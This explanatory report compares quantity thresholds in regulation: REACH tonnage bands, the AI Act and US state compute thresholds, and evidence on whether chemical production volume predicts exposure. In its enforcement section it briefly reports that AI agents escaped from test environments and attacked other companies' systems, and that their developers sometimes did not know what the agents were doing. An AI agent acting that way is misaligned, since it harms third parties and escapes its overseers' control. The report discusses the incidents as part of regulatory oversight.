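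The second is restriction, under which the Commission bans a substance or limits its use. In April 2026, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* restricted 2,4-dinitrotoluene, a carcinogen, in finished articles. A much larger restriction would cover PFAS as a group. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), an ECHA committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 and supported a ban with exceptions for particular uses. The Commission is expected to draft the legal text within three months, and member states will then vote on it. A group ban lets authorities act despite missing data, without waiting for a full set of tests on each substance.

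### How many substances are in each band

The last deadline for registering older substances, in 2018, covered volumes of 1 to 100 tonnes. By the end of that August, companies had completed 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, or about three per substance, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

ECHA's *Registration Statistics* gives a breakdown by volume. It is undated and probably older than the 2018 deadline, since it counts only 11,839 substances in all. For each substance it adds up the tonnage of every company with a full registration:

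| Total yearly volume, all companies | Substances |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 tonnes | 1,968 |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | 1,187 |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 1,699 |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 2,390 |
| Intermediates only | 4,595 |

About 27% of the substances had a total volume of 10 tonnes or less, not counting intermediates, which are chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals and are subject to lighter requirements. The share is probably higher now, because the 2018 deadline brought in many low-volume registrations.

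The total matters because companies that register the same substance share their data. If one company makes 5,000 tonnes of a solvent and another makes 5, the large one has to meet the requirements of all four annexes, and authorities can use its results to judge the small one's product too. The small company only has to share the cost of the data that its own band requires. Substances made only by small producers have the least data.

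### The argument over the lowest bands

The main argument for the bands is that the cost of data should be in proportion to the market. A 90-day study costs about the same however much of the substance a company sells. In an invented example, a full set of tests costs €500,000 and a substance sells for €20 a kilogram. A company that sells 2 tonnes a year earns €40,000, so the tests would cost more than twelve years' sales. For a company that sells 1,000 tonnes and earns €20 million, they would cost 2.5% of one year's sales. If every substance needed every test, companies would drop many low-volume products, including some that were safer than what replaced them. Testing would also use far more animals, often to study chemicals that few people ever touch.

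Critics object that the lowest band can miss serious hazards. A substance made at 8 tonnes a year could damage the liver over several months or reduce fertility, and no test in Annex VII is designed to find either effect. Annex III doesn't fill this gap because it can only bring in the rest of Annex VII. Authorisation and restriction don't fill it either, because someone must first suspect the hazard, and the missing tests are one of the main ways to discover it. Both processes are also slow. The Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, with 6 more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

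Defenders of the bands can reply that a small volume limits how many people a substance can harm, and that companies must still hand over any evidence of danger they already have. They can also point out that ECHA has trouble checking the data it already receives. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* reports that ECHA has checked 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes for compliance. Over five years, ECHA sent companies 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. In 2025 it checked 196 substances, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026). Filling known gaps for a chemical made at 5,000 tonnes would probably protect more people than a new study of one made at 5 tonnes.

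ECHA's workload is a good reason to check high-volume substances first, but a weaker reason not to test low-volume ones, because companies use test results to label their products and protect their workers without waiting for ECHA to read the file. The case for requiring less data in the lowest band depends more on whether low volume means low exposure. It often does for a substance that stays inside a few factories, but 8 tonnes of a substance used in a skin product could reach a very large number of people.

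One compromise would be to require a few extra tests in the lowest band for the hazards that matter most even in small amounts. In its October 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised a similar change to the data requirements, so that authorities could identify every carcinogen made or imported in the EU, whatever its volume.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

That promise was part of a planned revision of REACH, which the Commission postponed several times. The first version of the revision failed an internal quality review in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, as Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports.

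The Commission plans instead to simplify and update REACH through comitology, which lets it amend technical parts of a law with a committee of member states, without a new act. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that registration of polymers is no longer under consideration, but that the Commission could still propose requiring more data for the low-tonnage bands, because those requirements are in the annexes, which can be amended through comitology.

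The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, suggested in June 2026 using the procedure to add data requirements for newly defined hazard classes. It also reported that inspectors in 29 countries had carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Importers of those substances had not supplied even the data required for their tonnage band.

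*EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a separate package on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers that ministers approved in November. The four bands remained in place at the start of December 2026. The Commission can still add tests to a band by amending the annexes, but moving the thresholds at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tonnes would mean changing the articles of REACH. The Commission has said it won't propose a legislative revision during its current term.

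## How AI rules use training compute

Like REACH, the EU's AI Act adds duties at set quantities, with the first at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute and much heavier ones above 10^25. In the US, California and New York set a single compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and combine it with a company revenue test. Under all these laws, developers calculate their own compute, and in the EU they have to estimate it before the main training run starts.

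### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers but show how the Commission will enforce the act, describe two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the design of the model. For a large dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is:

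C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words or word fragments the model processes. If the developer runs the same text through the model several times, the text's tokens count each time.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how the parameter should change takes about four more.

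Here is the formula applied to two models:

- **70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25.
- **405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens:** 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below 10^26.

The amount of training data matters as much as the size of the model. The smaller model would cross 10^25 at its current size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The guidelines cite a real language model with 600 million parameters that took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the larger model.

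Using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count in the formula would overstate its compute, because the model uses only some of its parameters on each token.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, run at 50% of that speed, they take about eight weeks to train the larger model.

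A developer may use either method, or another, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The smaller model would stay below the 10^25 threshold even with a 30% error, since 6.3 × 10^24 plus 30% is about 8.2 × 10^24. But a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith could be slightly above the threshold.

### The lower EU figure

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Nobody can list all the tasks that would qualify a model as general-purpose, so the Commission uses training compute as an indication. It expects a model to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters and a lot of training data.

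The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative of whether a model is general-purpose, and the model's capabilities override it. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather, is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

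Both models in the example are far above this figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers must therefore:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
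- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based outside it.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license can be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. These exemptions don't apply to models in the higher class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

### The presumption above 10^25

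The legal test for that class is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

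Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the act's explanatory preamble, says that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the act came into force. It says the Commission should adjust the compute threshold as technology changes and add benchmarks to it. The Commission has the power to do both, but its 2025 guidelines said that until it used that power, only compute could trigger the presumption that a newly trained model has high-impact capabilities.

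The capability test gets harder to meet as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. More of the models above the threshold will therefore fall well short of the best ones. The presumption will then be wrong more often, and developers will have more reason to contest it.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company planning to train the 405-billion-parameter model would have two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that training will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification would give the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.8 × 10^25, and explain how the company calculated it.

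A company planning the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't have to notify anyone, but it should keep track of its compute during training and afterwards, because later work such as fine-tuning or generating private training data also counts. If the total reaches 10^25 FLOP, or the company learns that it will, the company has the same two weeks to give notice.

With its notification, the first company can argue that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The company might have used a lot of compute on a poor design, for example, or on data from which the model learned little. The company has the burden of proof and should submit test results, or forecasts of them if it hasn't trained the model yet. The European Commission also looks at how far the model exceeds the threshold, so an exception would be harder to justify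 at 3.8 × 10^25 than at 1.1 × 10^25.

The company cannot take its model out of the class by adding safeguards. If the model could help someone attack a power grid, for example, training it to refuse such requests does not change its classification, though the refusals can count later as a way of reducing the risk. Under US chemical law, by contrast, an applicant for EPA's low release and exposure exemption can meet the limits on worker exposure with protective equipment.

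Filing an argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end the day the company hears of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If the Commission rejects it, the extra duties apply from when the model met the condition for the class.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also put a model with less compute into the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists seven criteria:

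1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data;
3. the compute used in training, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy;
4. the types of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
5. results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
6. its reach among businesses, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
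7. the number of registered end users.

The Commission has to weigh the criteria together, and no single one is legally sufficient. A model with 12,000 business users isn't added to the class automatically, but its reach counts in favor of designation. The fifth criterion is the most useful for catching a model that is more capable than expected from its compute.

The Commission has to know enough about a model to designate it, but developers do not have to announce models below 10^25 FLOP before training them. The Commission may have to rely on the scientific panel, published test results and the documentation it can request from any general-purpose developer. Authorisation under REACH has a similar problem, since it also has no minimum quantity but applies only after someone suspects a hazard.

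Designation is also limited to general-purpose models. A model that can only design proteins would probably be too narrow to qualify, even though the annex mentions biological sequences, so EU regulators would have to address its risks under another law.

A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and every six months after that. The Commission also has a separate power to designate a model whose developer failed to notify it as required. In that case, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the developer.

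### What the developer must then do

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article that sets the extra duties. A developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities, such as damage to public health or security. It must report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

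These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. The act does not prescribe particular safeguards, so two models trained with the same compute can have very different protections. Developers can either follow a code of practice that sets out specific measures or explain to the Commission why their own measures are adequate.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide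 annual turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were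 possible.

This early test of the reporting duty has had mixed results so far. The Commission received reports it might not have had without the act, but it still had to ask how many incidents there had been and how many had occurred in Europe. According to Virkkunen, the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. No compute threshold can fix this, because a company that is required to report incidents may still fail to notice them.

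### Executive Order 14110 and its biological threshold

The US figure of 10^26 goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their training of models above this threshold, how they protected the parameters from theft, and what they found when they tested the models for dangerous behavior. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

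*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the order contained two definitions. One described dangerous models in general terms, as versatile models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The other was a numerical test to use until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

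The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A model that learns only about DNA or proteins doesn't need to learn history, French or programming, so it could become dangerous in its field with much less compute. In effect, the kind of harm a model might do determined which compute threshold applied. Similarly, under REACH, evidence that an older low-volume substance poses a severe hazard triggers tests that its tonnage alone would not.

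The lower threshold was still crude. A biological model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations might only predict crop yields, while a more dangerous one might need half as many. The threshold is also easy to confuse with the Commission's 10^23, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is versatile, not that it is biologically dangerous.

The order's numerical test covered a general model if and only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. Under the AI Act, exceeding 10^25 operations is normally enough for a model to be covered, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

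### The state laws

California's lawmakers tried several ways of combining compute with another test. The version of the bill SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have caught capable models that needed less compute. After critics said the bill would hold back innovation, legislators replaced that test with a cost requirement, so that a newly trained model was covered only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The cost requirement excluded no models at the time, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, but it would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill.

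SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies its financial test to the company instead of the model. According to the National Law Review, the law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute figure includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

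According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and to publish and follow a framework for managing them. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations can bring civil penalties.

Some duties do not depend on revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, though large developers must include more. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The committee also notes that legislators met objections by raising the revenue threshold and dropping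 independent audits that would have been required from 2030. The remaining duties depend heavily on what companies find and publish about themselves.

The compute and revenue tests can separate companies in ways that have little to do with how dangerous their models are. A startup with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but avoids the duties reserved for large developers. If its revenue passes $500 million the next year, those duties apply even if the model hasn't changed. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer. The revenue test makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford the paperwork, since revenue is a poor measure of what a company's model can do.

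New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 also has both a compute threshold and a revenue test.

The table shows how the thresholds compare as of December 2026:

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
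|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | About 10^23 FLOP and certain types of output (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or designation | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
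| California SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports on new models, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Also a published risk framework, risk assessments and fuller transparency reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Published safety protocols, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
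| Executive Order 14110, general models | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

The 405-billion-parameter model would bring its developer the heaviest duties in the EU and none under the California or New York thresholds.

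### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to choose which models to examine, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards those models need. Compute is suited to choosing models because developers know it before training, when there are no test results.

Training compute is a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs. Suppose two models each took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks while the other is mainly good at translation. The first may need strict limits on who can use it, and the second may not. A rule that set safeguards by compute would require the same ones for both, which would be too lax for the first or too strict for the second.

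Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to trigger duties that produce information about a model, and the safeguards to depend on that information. Such duties inform the regulator about the most advanced models and make companies spend money on understanding them. Regulators could still require some precautions based on compute alone, provided they could lift any that proved unnecessary. EPA does something like this when it restricts a new chemical by order and relaxes the order after seeing test results.

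The EU mostly follows this approach. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has to assess it, and the measures the developer must take depend largely on what it finds. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because the duty to protect the model applies from the start. This is easy to defend, since a company can loosen its security if tests show that the model is harmless, but it can't recover a dangerous model that someone has stolen and copied.

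California also leaves the choice of safeguards open, but it leaves most of that choice to the company, which writes its own framework. How well the filter works then depends on the company's judgment and on the public's ability to criticize what the company publishes.

A compute threshold also does nothing about dangerous models that fall below it. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. The EU can designate such a model if it is general-purpose, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. A developer that builds a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and has never started training a larger one, is therefore outside the law until the legislature amends it.

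## How well production volume predicts exposure

In 1995 EPA raised the limit of the low-volume exemption (LVE) from 1,000 to 10,000 kg a year. EPA argued that chemicals made in smaller quantities generally involve "correspondingly lower human exposures and environmental releases", and so generally present less risk. In the same document, EPA explained that it was also creating LoREX, the exemption based on exposure, because production volume is "only an indirect indicator" of exposures and releases. These statements are compatible, since volume might predict exposure fairly well across thousands of chemicals but very poorly for one of them.

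EPA cited its experience reviewing more than 25,000 new chemicals since 1979. It wrote that very few of those made at 1,000 to 10,000 kg a year posed significantly greater risks than the chemicals already exempt. It also noted that in nine years it had never used its power to revoke an exemption after the review period.

Neither point is strong evidence. When EPA estimates the risk of a new chemical, it starts from the volume the company may make, so low-volume chemicals tend to look safer whether or not they are. The lack of revocations is also weak evidence, because companies had no duty to look for information that would lead to one. A better test would compare volume with independently measured exposures.

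### From kilograms to doses

Between the factory and a person's body, two things happen to a chemical. Some share of it escapes into air, water or homes, and people then breathe in, swallow or absorb some share of what escaped. The second share is the intake fraction. Together they give the total amount that a population takes in:

total intake = production volume × share released × intake fraction

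The table applies this to three invented chemicals. The first is an intermediate that a factory uses up inside sealed equipment.

| Chemical | Made per year | Share released | Intake fraction | Total intake per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed intermediate | 1,000,000 kg | 0.01%, outdoors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 g |
| Additive for factory coatings | 2,000 kg | 5%, outdoors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 g |
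| Ingredient of a household cleaning spray | 2,000 kg | 100%, indoors | 1 in 1,000 | 2 kg |

The company makes 500 times as much of the intermediate as of the coating additive, but people take in the same amount of each. They take in 20,000 times as much of the spray ingredient as of the additive, although the company makes the same amount of both. The intake fraction is much higher indoors because people are close to the source and the air carries the chemical away slowly.

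Volume predicts exposure well among chemicals with the same use, but poorly among chemicals with different uses, because the other two factors can vary far more than volume does. If sales of the spray double, total intake roughly doubles. But *Human Chemical Exposure from Background Emissions in the United States* modeled average daily doses of 95 organic chemicals and found that the largest was about ten trillion times the smallest (13 orders of magnitude). A chemical made at a million tonnes a year has only 100,000 times the volume of one at the LVE limit.

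Before EPA finalized the 1995 rule, several commenters suggested an exemption for intermediates that never leave the site where they are made. EPA declined, saying that LoREX, which has no volume limit, would be more versatile.

A chemical's use doesn't always reveal how it reaches people. *Integrating Monitoring and Biomonitoring Data with Mechanistic Models* examined a group of semivolatile (slowly evaporating) chemicals, most of them used mainly indoors. Food contaminated through the outdoor environment was still an important source of total exposure, and sometimes the largest.

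### What a cap on volume can guarantee

Even without data on how a chemical is used, a volume limit caps total intake, because people cannot take in more of a chemical than companies make. If 340 million Americans shared 10,000 kg equally and swallowed all of it, each would get about 29 milligrams a year. For a 70 kg adult this is roughly 0.001 mg per kg of body weight a day, about a third of the dose at which EPA's guidelines count the general population as substantially exposed.

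The guarantee is weak for smaller groups. The same 10,000 kg divided among 1,000 workers is 10 kg each, enough to harm them if the chemical is toxic and the controls are poor. A cap therefore limits the total dose across all people but not how much of it any one person receives.

A cap on production volume also limits the whole population's exposure less than it seems to, because real exposures to chemicals are usually tiny. In *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*, Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019) estimated the typical American's intake of 114 chemicals. The geometric mean across the chemicals was 0.16 billionths of a gram per kg of body weight a day, which would total about 1.4 kg a year if every American took in that much. A chemical made at the LVE limit would match this average if people took in one part in 7,000 of it. The highest intake was of diethyl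 phthalate, at about a millionth of a gram per kg a day, or nearly 9,000 kg a year for the whole country, which an LVE chemical could hardly match.

### Testing volume against urine and blood

The best direct evidence comes from ExpoCast, an EPA research project that predicts exposure to thousands of chemicals from easily available information. Its researchers check their predictions against the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) analyzes blood and urine from a representative sample of Americans.

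The survey measures concentrations, so the researchers have to estimate doses from them. They assume that the amount of a chemical leaving the body each day equals the amount entering it. Suppose a person's urine contains 2 micrograms of a breakdown product for every gram of creatinine, a waste product excreted fairly steadily. If the person excretes 1.5 grams of creatinine a day, they also excrete 3 micrograms of the breakdown product, or about 0.04 micrograms per kg of body weight for a 70 kg adult. The researchers then convert this into the weight of the original chemical. Several chemicals can produce the same breakdown product, so more than one combination of exposures often fits the samples, and the researchers generate many of these combinations.

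The first study, *High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project* (Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues, 2013), found that information on use predicted exposure best. The chemicals that the survey could detect in people generally had consumer or indoor uses. *High Throughput Heuristics Can Forecast Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals* (Wambaugh, 2013) gives the regressions, which cover 82 chemicals. Whether a chemical had a source close to people, such as a product in the home, explained 10% of the variation in exposure between chemicals by itself. Adding production volume raised this to 12%.

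Adding any predictor to a regression, even a useless one, tends to raise this percentage, so the researchers also scored each regression with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra predictors. Lower scores are better, and adding volume made the score slightly worse, moving it from 474.98 to 475.67. When the researchers also added two detailed models of how chemicals travel through the environment, the variation explained rose to only 15%.

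Wambaugh (2019), in *The Systematic Empirical Evaluation of Models (SEEM) framework*, later said that this test had been unfair to the two environmental models. These models describe chemicals released far from people, but the researchers had judged them on all chemicals, including those people encounter at home. Volume had a similar problem, because a kilogram in a cleaning spray counted the same as a kilogram in a sealed reactor.

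In the second study, volume did better. According to Wambaugh (2014), in *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project*, the researchers took 106 chemicals and searched a list of use categories, physical properties and production volume for the best small set of predictors. They added two columns of random numbers to the list as a check, and the search correctly left both out. It settled on five predictors:

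- use in both consumer products and industrial processes
- use in industrial processes but not in consumer products
- use as the active ingredient of a pesticide
- use as another ingredient of a pesticide
- production volume

Production volume and four use categories together explained about half the variation in exposure, and the same five predictors worked for every group the researchers analyzed by age, sex and body-mass index. Volume improved the predictions enough to be included, but the overall figure does not separate its contribution from that of the use categories.

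The researchers then used the five predictors to rank nearly 8,000 chemicals. *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014) reports that most of the top ten were substances scientists know very little about. The ranking had at least one large error. The central estimate for triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient, was about 2,000 times lower than estimates in a 2008 EPA assessment. The model grouped triclosan with the active ingredients of pesticides, most of which reach people in very small amounts. Like a volume limit, a use category can include chemicals with very different exposures.

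In the third study, Ring and colleagues added blood samples and sorted chemicals by whether they reach people through consumer products, food, pesticides or industrial releases. A model that combined 13 predictors, including volume, explained about 80% of the variation in exposure. Relative to the model's baseline, people took in 145 times as much of a chemical if it reached them through consumer products and 21 times as much if it reached them through food.

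Production volume predicted exposure less well. When the researchers tested it together with the other predictors, it had a statistically significant link to exposure only for pesticides. When they tested it alone, the link was also significant for chemicals in consumer products, but not for industrial releases.

| Study | Chemicals | Variation explained by the full model | Contribution of volume |
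|---|---|---|---|
| Wambaugh and colleagues, 2013 | 82 | About 15% | 2 percentage points beyond use near people |
| Wambaugh, 2014 | 106 | About 50% | One of the five best predictors, share not separated |
| Ring and colleagues, 2019 | 114 | About 80% | Significant for pesticides; for consumer products only when tested alone |

The rising percentages partly reflect better models, but they probably also overstate how well the models predict. Ring and colleagues tested their model on the same 114 chemicals they had fitted it to, which usually gives a better result than testing on new chemicals. Some predictors had the wrong sign. For example, higher official estimates of how much of a chemical people eat went with lower measured intakes. The three studies also came from overlapping teams using the same survey, so they aren't independent.

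EPA still uses the method of Ring and colleagues for the US population exposure estimates in one of its online chemical databases, according to the database's manual, *CCD Help Pages*.

Across this evidence, use predicted exposure better than volume did, and adding volume improved predictions only modestly once use was known. This fits the arithmetic above. It is fairly favorable to the LVE, because applicants have to tell EPA what the chemical is for and then keep to those uses. It is less favorable to rules based on tonnage alone, as the main data bands of REACH largely are.

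Regulators use volume anyway because it is often the only exposure-related data they have. Most chemicals have no other public data of this kind, according to Wambaugh. Of the 7,968 chemicals for which the second study made predictions, 4,182 had no recorded use in any of its four categories. A regulator reviewing a new chemical can ask the applicant for the missing information, but one sorting through thousands of existing chemicals can't easily do that.

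### Why the studies say little about small volumes

None of these studies can show whether 10,000 kg is the right limit for the LVE. Their volume data come from reports that companies file with EPA when a site makes at least 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kg) of a chemical a year. That threshold is just above the LVE limit, so the researchers had no figures for chemicals made in exempt quantities. Ring and colleagues assumed 12,500 pounds for every chemical missing from the reports, whether companies made 50 kg of it a year or 9,000 kg.

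The assumption slightly affects the predictions. With it, the researchers found 1,880 chemicals for which they could not rule out that the typical American takes in more than 0.1 mg per kg of body weight a day. That count would rise to 1,962 if companies made the unreported chemicals at just under 25,000 pounds.

The figures for larger volumes were also rough. EPA publishes them in wide bands, such as 1 million to 10 million pounds, and the researchers used the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale. Where a company had kept its volume confidential, they used an average. Errors of this kind usually make a predictor look weaker than it is, so volume may predict exposure somewhat better than the studies found.

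The choice of chemicals is a bigger problem. Of the 106 chemicals in the second study, 76 were active ingredients of pesticides, which fall under a separate law and can't get an LVE for that use. Only 14 were industrial chemicals without consumer uses, a category that would presumably include many LVE chemicals. Volume predicted exposure best for pesticides, the pathway least relevant to the exemption.

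NHANES also samples the general population, so a chemical that 40 workers handle every day would barely affect the national median, even if all 40 had dangerous exposures. Testing the LVE properly would require samples from the people who make and use exempt chemicals, matched with the actual production volumes. EPA could get the volumes from the companies' records, but finding and sampling the workers would be much harder.

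### Persistent chemicals

Ring and colleagues' model explained only 3% of the variation in exposure across six of the 114 chemicals, which the researchers attributed to uncertainty about emissions. The six were DDT, four other old pesticides and one polychlorinated biphenyl (PCB), an industrial chemical. All six appear in the Stockholm Convention, an international treaty that bans or reduces the production of persistent pollutants. The survey could still detect very small amounts of them in people's blood. Current production is a poor guide to exposure to a chemical that companies made decades ago and that has not yet broken down.

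The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a company releases 100 kg of a chemical every year, and a constant proportion of whatever is in the environment breaks down. The stock grows until the amount breaking down each year equals the amount released. At that point:

long-run stock = yearly release × half-life / ln 2

The half-life is the number of years half of the chemical takes to break down, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The last column of the table shows how much would remain after 20 years if the company stopped after ten.

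| Half-life | Stock after 10 years of releases | Long-run stock if releases continue | Left 10 years after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.8 kg | 2.8 kg | Practically nothing |
| 1 year | 144 kg | 144 kg | 0.14 kg |
| 50 years | 930 kg | 7,200 kg | 810 kg |

Yearly releases are the same in all three rows, but the long-run stock is about 2,600 times larger in the last row than in the first. For the chemical with a one-week half-life to reach a stock of 7,200 kg, companies would have to release about 260,000 kg every year, which is 26 times the yearly production limit for an LVE holder.

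A chemical can build up in the environment without exposing people to a meaningful amount, because it may end up buried in sediment or heavily diluted in the ocean. A chemical with a half-life of 50 years also needs about 166 years to reach 90% of its long-run stock. The last column shows a more practical difficulty. If scientists discover after ten years that the chemical with the one-week half-life is toxic, stopping production solves the problem within a couple of months. If the half-life is 50 years, most of what the company released is still there a decade after it stops.

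Chemicals can build up in the body in the same way. Ring and colleagues estimated intake from blood samples by multiplying the concentration in the blood by the clearance, which is the volume of blood the body in effect clears of the chemical each day. For PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS, they used a clearance of 0.000081 liters per kg of body weight a day. At that clearance, a person who takes in 1 nanogram per kg a day would eventually have about 12,000 nanograms in each liter of blood. If the clearance were 1 liter per kg a day, the same intake would lead to 1 nanogram per liter.

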